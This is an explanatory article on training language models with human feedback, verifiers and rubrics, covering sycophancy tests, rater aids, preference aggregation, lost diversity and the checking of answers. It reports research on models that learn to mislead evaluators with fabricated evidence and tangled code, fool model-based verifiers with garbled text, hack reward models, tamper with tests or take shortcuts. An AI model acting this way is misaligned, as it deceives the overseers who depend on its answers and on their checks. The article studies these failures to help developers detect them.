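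The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and one to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they imitated a rater. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available and 0 otherwise.

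Training made the answers more convincing but hardly more correct. False approvals are the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counted only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
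| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' effort did not drop after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and on programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. The trained reading model produced more plausible fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model produced tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

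When the researchers rewarded the models for actual correctness, the models improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The models were small and the time limits short, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But many raters work under similar time pressure, and a developer who spot-checks a few answers can be fooled the same way.

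### Tests to run

The opinion swap is the easiest test to run. A developer takes a few hundred texts of known quality and asks the policy to assess each one twice, once with the user claiming to have written it and once with the user saying they dislike it. The assessments should differ in tact but not in substance. The developer can do the same with factual questions by having the user suggest a right answer in one version and a wrong answer in the other.

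A challenge such as "Are you sure?" needs a control, since changing an answer is sometimes correct. The developer should challenge both right and wrong answers and compare how often the policy changes each. If the rates are similar, the policy is responding to pressure rather than evidence. The wording of the challenge affects the result, so Blank and colleagues averaged over 11 challenges. It also helps to record the probability the policy assigned to its first answer, and to repeat the test with a user profile or remembered conversation included.

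Developers can test the reward model before using it to train a model. For each prompt containing a false belief, they sample agreeing and correcting answers from the starting model and compare the average scores, as Shapira and colleagues did. The two groups should be similar in length, because reward models are known to favor long answers. Developers should also compare the averages of exp(*r*/β), since high scores count for more in training. To check the preference data, they should label users' claims as valid or invalid and count how often raters preferred the agreeing answer when the claim was invalid.

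For answers that are hard to check, the most informative test compares quick ratings with careful ones. The developer samples answers to the same questions from the model before and after training, mixes them, and has ordinary raters judge them under ordinary conditions. Experts without a time limit, or a verifier where one exists, then determine which answers are right. If ordinary raters approve a larger share of the wrong answers after training, the policy's wrong answers have become more persuasive. The sample has to be fairly large, because with 100 wrong answers from each version and one rating per answer, a rise in false approvals from 40% to 55% is only about two standard errors.

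Inspecting a model's internal activity is not yet a substitute. Wen and colleagues tested a method that uses this activity to detect deliberately sabotaged programs. It detects them almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the model they had trained.

### Better raters, more time and AI help

Rating errors arise partly because raters are hurried and inexperienced, so developers can reduce them by hiring better raters or giving them more time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote raised this to 80.6%. In a later round, individuals from the same pool, who had more practice by then, reached 82.7%.

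Extra time helps raters less when they lack knowledge. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to review code into which other contractors had inserted errors. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each example, but some did not know the software libraries involved. They caught far fewer of the errors than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write critiques.

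That result suggests giving raters an AI critic. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered its rating in 24% of cases. Second raters who worked without critiques did so in 6% of cases. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. The critic also invented problems more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough critiques than contractors alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone.

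What the assistant shows raters also affects their accuracy. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time. It was more accurate than the raters overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. On those sentences, showing raters its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict brought no significant improvement, because raters then followed it when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) identifies the same difficulty in helping people judge a system they know is mostly right.

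The best arrangement used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident, and otherwise used a majority vote of people who were shown the AI's evidence. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. Practice may explain a good part of that gain, since more experienced raters later reached 90.3% without help. By then the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. A team that gives its raters an assistant should therefore keep measuring whether they do better with it.

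Another proposal is debate, in which one model attacks another's answer and a weaker judge decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way to label rewards. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, including debate, in which all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing raters two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor misled them.

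Developers can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for agreeing with false beliefs that stops training from making such agreement more common. In the example above, where agreement scores 0.05 too much, the penalty is 0.05, and the policy goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the starting model. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement with falsehoods, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

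McAleese and colleagues say that comparing a policy trained on AI-assisted ratings with one trained on unassisted ratings would settle how much the AI help improves the policy. They considered this experiment too expensive and instead assumed that catching more errors leads to a better policy. They warn that this assumption could fail if the AI critics remove some human biases but add consistent ones of their own.

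## When raters disagree and answers grow alike

Raters can disagree even when none of them makes a mistake, because people want different things. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so fitting the model combines conflicting preferences, often without anyone deciding how. Training the policy also makes its answers more alike, even on prompts where raters would accept many different ones.

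### What one score cannot represent

Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers. One group ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each answer wins half its comparisons overall, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score, just as it would if the raters had no preference among them.

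Now suppose A is worth one point more than B to each of 60% of raters, and ten points less to each of the other 40%. On average, A is worse by 3.4 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10). But if everyone picks the answer they like better, A wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. The data would be identical if both groups cared equally. With a β as small as InstructGPT's, the optimal policy would almost never give B.

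Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. This helps most users a little and seriously harms the students who need the money.

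### Preference learning as a vote

The customers' incomes are an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Other examples are the instructions a rater followed and the day of the week. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers.

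*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the fitted scores rank answers by their actual average win rates. At the best fit, the gradients on each answer's score cancel, so its average predicted win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the actual win rates must follow the same order. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Real reward models can't adjust each score as freely, and some simple ones can rank an answer below another that every rater likes less.

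An answer's Borda count depends on its competitors. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and the developer adds B2, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Everyone prefers B to B2, and nobody changes their mind about A:

| Average win rate | A and B only | With B2 added | If A's supporters misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| B2 | | 20% | 50% |

B now comes out ahead of A because it easily beats its own paraphrase. In the last column, A's supporters restore A's lead by falsely claiming to prefer B2 to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport in this way. Paraphrases are common in preference data, since models often give the same answer in different words. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to give less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but the developer then has to decide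 how to measure similarity.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, every answer gets a mean and a standard deviation, and the chance that A beats B is

Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)),

where Φ turns a value on a bell curve into the probability of falling below it. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. A wide spread is a sign that hidden context affects how people judge the answer.

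They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They hid this difference from the reward models, then measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving:

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
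|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the low end of each answer's range of scores, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. With the mean score, the distributional model did worse than the ordinary one. These figures are for reward models, and a policy trained against them could behave differently.

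The method can flag a disagreement, but it can't determine from a 60–40 split whether the minority is badly served. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone. More information from each rater can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person, but not one, can reveal which kinds of rater exist and how common they are. Developers should therefore record which choices came from the same rater.

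### Serving people who disagree

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy, without scoring answers, to do as well as possible against whichever rival policy would beat it most often. In the three-way cycle, the policy gives each answer a third of the time, so no rival can win more than half of comparisons. But when one answer wins a majority against each of the others, the policy always gives that answer, so it would still leave out the grants.

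*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit they deliver. It assumes that people choose less consistently when they care less. If someone with the strongest possible preference chooses accordingly 99.3% of the time, Nash learning without a KL limit guarantees a ratio of at most about 2.5, and no method that gets one comparison per user can guarantee a lower one. As choices become more consistent, RLHF's worst-case ratio becomes at least about twice that of Nash learning, and with a KL limit it can grow exponentially. These are theoretical worst cases, so they do not show how much real users lose.

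Their assumption matters in the grants example too. If people with a one-point preference chose A only 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, A would win 44% of comparisons, and both methods would favour B.

Other proposals tailor answers to the user. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several, including PAL, which learns personalised reward models, and Group Preference Optimization, which adapts to a group's preferences. *Position* (2026) distinguishes three aims: presenting the range of reasonable views, giving each view as often as the population holds it, and taking a particular view on request.

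A deployed model still needs a default for users it knows nothing about, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that companies optimising for consistency and scale tend to reward a single coherent pattern of answers. But developers can choose the default deliberately instead of leaving it to a Borda count. The admissions chatbot, for example, could mention grants briefly to everyone, or ask about income. Giving grant information to a random 40% of students would match the split in opinion but fail many who need it. *Position* argues that developers should set non-negotiable limits first, even though these rule out many actual human preferences.

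A model with a default can also still adapt once it learns more. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that training can damage this ability. They trained three models towards one side of everyday value conflicts, such as individual choice against loyalty to a group. The models came to choose the trained side on nearly all new questions, and eventually did so even when told to answer from the other side. By the end, Llama 3.1 almost never answered correctly both when told to take the trained side and when told to take the other. A short round of fine-tuning on recognising which answer expressed which view raised its success rate above 90% and left its default largely unchanged. Real post-training combines many values and is rarely so one-sided, but developers can run the same check by asking a model for its default view and then for the opposite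 one.

Dierking and colleagues also tried letting a developer set the default directly by specifying how often each view should appear. Training then penalises departures from that mix while still maximising reward. In two preliminary runs, this moved the policy's answers closer to the target on one value while raising reward on another.

### Why training narrows the answers

Reward maximisation reduces variety because it favours the highest-scoring answer over others that are nearly as good. If two jokes are equally funny but the reward model scores one slightly higher by chance, a small β can make the other rare.

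Raters' liking for familiar text adds to this. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias and model the reward as

*r*(*y*) = quality + α ln π₀(*y*),

where π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability for the answer, a rough measure of how typical it is. Putting this into the formula for the best possible policy gives

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β).

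Among equally good answers, training therefore raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose three equally good jokes start at 50%, 30% and 20%, and α is 0.1. With β = 0.1 the power is 2, and the most typical joke's share rises to 66%. With β = 0.02 the power is 6, and its share rises to 95%.

To look for this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset that raters had judged equally correct. Answers that were more probable under a base model got higher ratings for overall helpfulness, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. These values come from per-token probabilities, so they can't be used directly in the formula above. Typical answers may also be clearer, which would make part of the preference reasonable. But if raters have this bias, collecting more of their comparisons will not remove it.

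### How much variety is lost

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. The RLHF model wrote better summaries, including of news articles, but its summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. Raising the KL penalty, which should have helped preserve variety, made the summaries worse and even less varied.

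More recent work shows that much of the loss of variety can happen before preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured how much Tülu 3's poems differed in meaning, on a scale where 100% is the most varied. The base model scored 45.4%, supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 20.8%, and DPO to 10.8%.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of OLMo 3 through training on 15 tasks. The table gives changes in variety of meaning as a percentage of the base model's:

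| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RLVR only) | | | | 93% |

The Think version's fine-tuning data came from only two models, which probably explains why it lost so much variety early on. RL-Zero kept far more variety but was much less accurate, solving 50 to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

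Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, and 57 to 64% remained on mathematics. Stories became better but more formulaic. A language model judge preferred stories from Think and Instruct over the base model's more than 97% of the time, but variety fell by 63%.

The loss matters whenever someone samples a model repeatedly. Taking the most common of 16 answers to school mathematics problems raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly identical. *PRISM* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning also stalls once a policy keeps producing the same attempt. The problem affects random choices too. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose evenly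 among options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs vary more than the data they should match.

### Getting variety back

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no training. The user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. When Tülu 3 wrote poems after DPO, the method kept about 67% of the base model's variety, compared with 24% for ordinary prompting.

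Much of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling may come from asking for a list. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. The probabilities helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions that have many right answers. GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked plainly for all of them, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A plain list is therefore worth trying first.

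Prompting has not recovered all the lost variety, so developers who need more should also change the training. Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking fine-tuning examples from many different models. Developers should measure variety after each stage, counting only good answers, so they do not mistake the removal of errors for a loss of useful variety.

### What verifiers and rubrics inherit

When a question has one right answer, a verifier has no conflicting preferences to combine. It also rewards every correct solution equally, however familiar the text. Training with a verifier can still narrow the range of solutions. In OLMo 3 Instruct, the RLVR stage removed 37% of the base model's variety on school mathematics. That stage had no KL penalty, so nothing in the reward kept the most common correct method from displacing the others. The effect depends on the task. RL-Zero kept 99% of its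 variety when trained to follow checkable instructions and 88% when trained on code.

A rubric doesn't resolve conflicting preferences, because someone still has to choose its criteria and weights. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about constitutions, the written principles that some developers use in training. But a rubric makes the choice visible, and a criterion requiring information about grants would protect low-income students whatever most customers prefer. Rubric scores would still have typicality bias if the judge also favored familiar text, and training on them could reduce variety if one style of answer met the criteria most reliably.

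## Using a program to check the answer

When a verifier replaces the reward model in the third step of RLHF, nobody has to compare answers, so developers focus on choosing tasks and writing the verifier.

### From a task to a reward

The tasks need answers that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 software bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a random guess among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time.

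For mathematics, the policy has to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where the program can find it. The program then has to recognize that answers written differently, such as 1/2 and 0.5, can be the same number. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives a workable procedure. The program extracts the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it with the open-source library Math-Verify, and compares the result with the reference answer as text. If they differ, the program uses Math-Verify to test whether the two expressions are equivalent. It first puts the reference answer in a box too, because parsing it without one can change the expression.

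For programming problems, the check is a set of test inputs with known correct outputs. DeepSeek took problems from two contest sites that do not publish their tests, so it had a language model write programs to generate inputs, including some large enough that slow solutions would run out of time. It then ran existing submissions on the tests, discarded the tests that correct submissions failed, and from the rest chose those that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

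### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

GRPO calculates each answer's advantage from the rewards of the whole group of answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Every token gets its answer's advantage, and the update uses PPO's clipped objective.

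| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the policy gets a question right half the time, the group contains both right and wrong answers in 99% of cases. At a success rate of 5% or 95% the figure is 34%, and at 1% it is 8%.

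Developers therefore sample answers before training and drop questions that are too easy or too hard. For *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew eight answers to each question about an image and kept the question only if at least one answer failed on something essential. This left 9,551 of the 38,870 questions in one collection. Filtering out hard questions needs more care, because a model that answers a question correctly 5% of the time will fail all eight tries about two-thirds of the time. The questions worth keeping also change as the policy improves, so some methods also discard groups of answers that all receive the same score during training.

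The group average replaces PPO's value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. Long reasoning also makes a value model's task difficult, because the model must predict the final reward from a partial answer that the policy may later correct. On a mathematics benchmark, DeepSeek found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with PPO's usual settings and almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantages are therefore that it uses less memory and computation and needs less tuning. Its disadvantage is that it treats all tokens in an answer alike. If one bad step in ten spoils the result, the nine good steps become less likely too. Good steps gain probability only over many answers, because they appear more often in right ones.

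### What DeepSeek-R1 changed

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 together with R1-Zero, which tested this method in nearly pure form. R1-Zero started from a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek instructed it only to give its reasoning and then an answer, each between its own tags. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the model used the tags, not on how it reasoned.

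Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million answers. That is about 20 times as many as InstructGPT wrote during its reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics contest for strong school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. The average contestant scored much lower. The model's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

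DeepSeek said it didn't use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken more compute and complicated the training process.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned on readable examples, ran a round of reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again and ran a second round. It used preference reward models only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. In that round, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than by people.

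R1's reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as its pretraining. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) puts the figure above 170% for Beam, a model from October 2026, and estimates about 400% for Inkling 2 Small, from November.

### When the check is wrong

A verifier takes little compute to run, gives the same verdict every time and leaves no human rater for the policy to please. But it can be wrong. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used answer matchers. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. They did worse on harder questions and with stronger models, whose answers take more varied forms. A matcher may treat 3 hours and 180 minutes as different answers, and *TinyV* (2025) gives an example in which the two answers differ only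 by a plus sign before an infinity symbol.

How much such errors matter depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Let *m* be the share of right answers that the verifier rejects and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A right answer then earns 1 − *m* on average and a wrong one earns *f*, so the difference that drives learning shrinks from 1 to

1 − *m* − *f*.

With *m* = 0.14 and *f* near 0, the difference is 0.86, so learning slows but still goes in the right direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which reduces the difference to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for only 30% of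 questions were flipped.

Errors that the policy can trigger are far more dangerous. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and true accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

Replacing a strict matcher with a more flexible language model is risky. Huang and colleagues first had a small model recheck only the answers that the matcher rejected. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took about a quarter longer. They then fine-tuned a model for checking. It was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but during training the policy learned to fool it, and the best version of the policy reached only 55.6%. Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning before deciding were easy to fool with empty or garbled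 text, while those that gave a verdict directly were much more robust. Developers should therefore test any model-based verifier on such nonsense answers before training, and have a separate checker mark a sample of accepted answers during training.

Software tests more often err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, to 80 times their original number, pass rates fell by up to 19 to 29%. The effect on training varies. In one study, weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged, because the policy did not learn to produce more of the wrong programs that passed. The outcome was worse in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, in which the two simplest tests set the reward. Software agents that can edit files may also tamper with the tests.

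### Right answers from bad reasoning

A model rewarded for its final answer gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a sound argument. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether another model can work out the answer from the written reasoning alone, and whether that reasoning affects the answer at all. It concludes that rewarding correct answers does not ensure either.

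The policy may also learn a shortcut. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained models on two problems that each have a single best solution: scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. Scores rose, but often because training had reinforced superficial rules of thumb. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case in logic, where the program checked only whether each example had the right label. Some models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them. A stricter check that tested the rule itself removed the shortcut. For ordinary mathematics, someone has to read a sample of correct answers to find shortcuts.

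### Gains from random rewards

A rise in accuracy after training with a verifier does not by itself show that the policy learned from being told which answers were right. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. With random rewards, other model families gained little or got worse.

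*Spurious Rewards* offers clipping as an explanation. Random advantages should cancel out on average, but clipping can favour behaviour that is already common. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. This Qwen model already often reasoned in code, which is associated with higher accuracy.

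Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had been trained on the test problems. When given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It never did so on a benchmark released after the model. Wu and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave steady gains. They also found that the chat format used in training had lowered the model's starting score, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the same concern about starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*.

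Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated problems and two versions of the open model OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more task-focused text. They trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When those answers came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average, and its best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. The earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and never finished above 9.5%. Random rewards can apparently bring out an ability that a model already has but rarely uses, although the results vary widely between runs.

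A rise in a benchmark score is weak evidence that a verifier works. A developer can test whether it does by training a second copy of the policy with random rewards, repeating the comparison on another model family, and using test questions written after both models' training data was collected.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

The random-reward results raise the question of whether correct rewards also mostly bring out what the model could already do. Researchers often test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* tries. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and after training it always solves eight and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 80%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 80%.

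*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern across several model families. Trained models did better with one try, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 tries. Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24. Unlike reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers did extend what a model could solve.

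The opposing argument is that making each step more reliable can give a model a new ability. If a solution needs 30 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a billion tries. Raising each step to 95% brings the success rate to 21%. The model could already do each step, but in practice it could not complete the full solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses theory and experiments to argue that training on solvable sub-tasks builds reasoning paths that the base model lacked. The order of tasks matters because a policy that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of tasks can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

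In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined what training changes in a model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's token only where the two models' most probable tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. The combination of the two models also solved 67.5% of problems within 256 tries, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Making the base model favour its own most probable answers brought no consistent gain on AIME, so training had added something more specific than confidence. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to the view of Yue and colleagues.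 It found that training changed the model's final output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

Most of the evidence favours sharpening for small models trained on a fixed set of problems. It is much less informative about the largest models, whose reinforcement learning now uses far more computing than any of these experiments. Comparing a trained model with its base model is also becoming harder. Lambert notes that mid-training now includes examples of step-by-step reasoning, and that it is unclear whether a base model with minimal reasoning ability still exists. Even R1-Zero's base model was trained on many web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. Measuring both pass@1 and pass@k is still useful to developers, since a drop in pass@k is a sign that training is losing solutions the model once had.

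### Tasks without a checkable answer

When a question has a definite answer that nobody has written down, a developer can reward the policy for agreeing with its own most common answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, only 37% of these majority answers were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because even when the majority answer was wrong, other wrong answers seldom matched it. The rewards can become less accurate with longer training. In another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Independently checking even a fraction of the answers prevents much of this damage.

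A program can check a proof if the policy writes it in a formal language such as Lean. The program determines whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.

Writing has no answer key. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say that a reliable reward for writing is hard to construct. For such tasks, they had people create examples for fine-tuning and ran reinforcement learning only briefly.

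For many tasks, a program can check only part of the answer. It can check a figure that someone reads off a chart, for example, but not whether the accompanying explanation is clear. Yu and colleagues divide such tasks into separate criteria, use programs to check those that have definite answers, and leave the rest to a judge. In their system, RLVR is the special case in which a program can check every criterion.

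## Writing a rubric and scoring answers with it

When no program can check a criterion, a judge has to decide whether an answer meets it, and that decision depends on the criterion's wording. Developers began with a few principles meant for any prompt and have since moved to detailed lists, each written for a single prompt.

### From general principles to criteria for one prompt

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles about harmlessness for training Anthropic's models. One was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". First, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests according to randomly drawn principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. Then a language model chose one answer from each pair the fine-tuned model wrote, following a principle drawn at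 random for that pair. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on these 182,831 choices and 135,296 human choices about helpfulness. The language model's choices replaced human ratings of harm, but the researchers still trained the policy against a single score learned from comparisons.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm, at a given level of helpfulness. Part of the difference probably came from a change of instructions. The raters who produced the older data had often rewarded evasive answers, whereas Anthropic asked the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer answers that explained the model's objection to a request. Too much training also led to over-optimisation, and models added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts.

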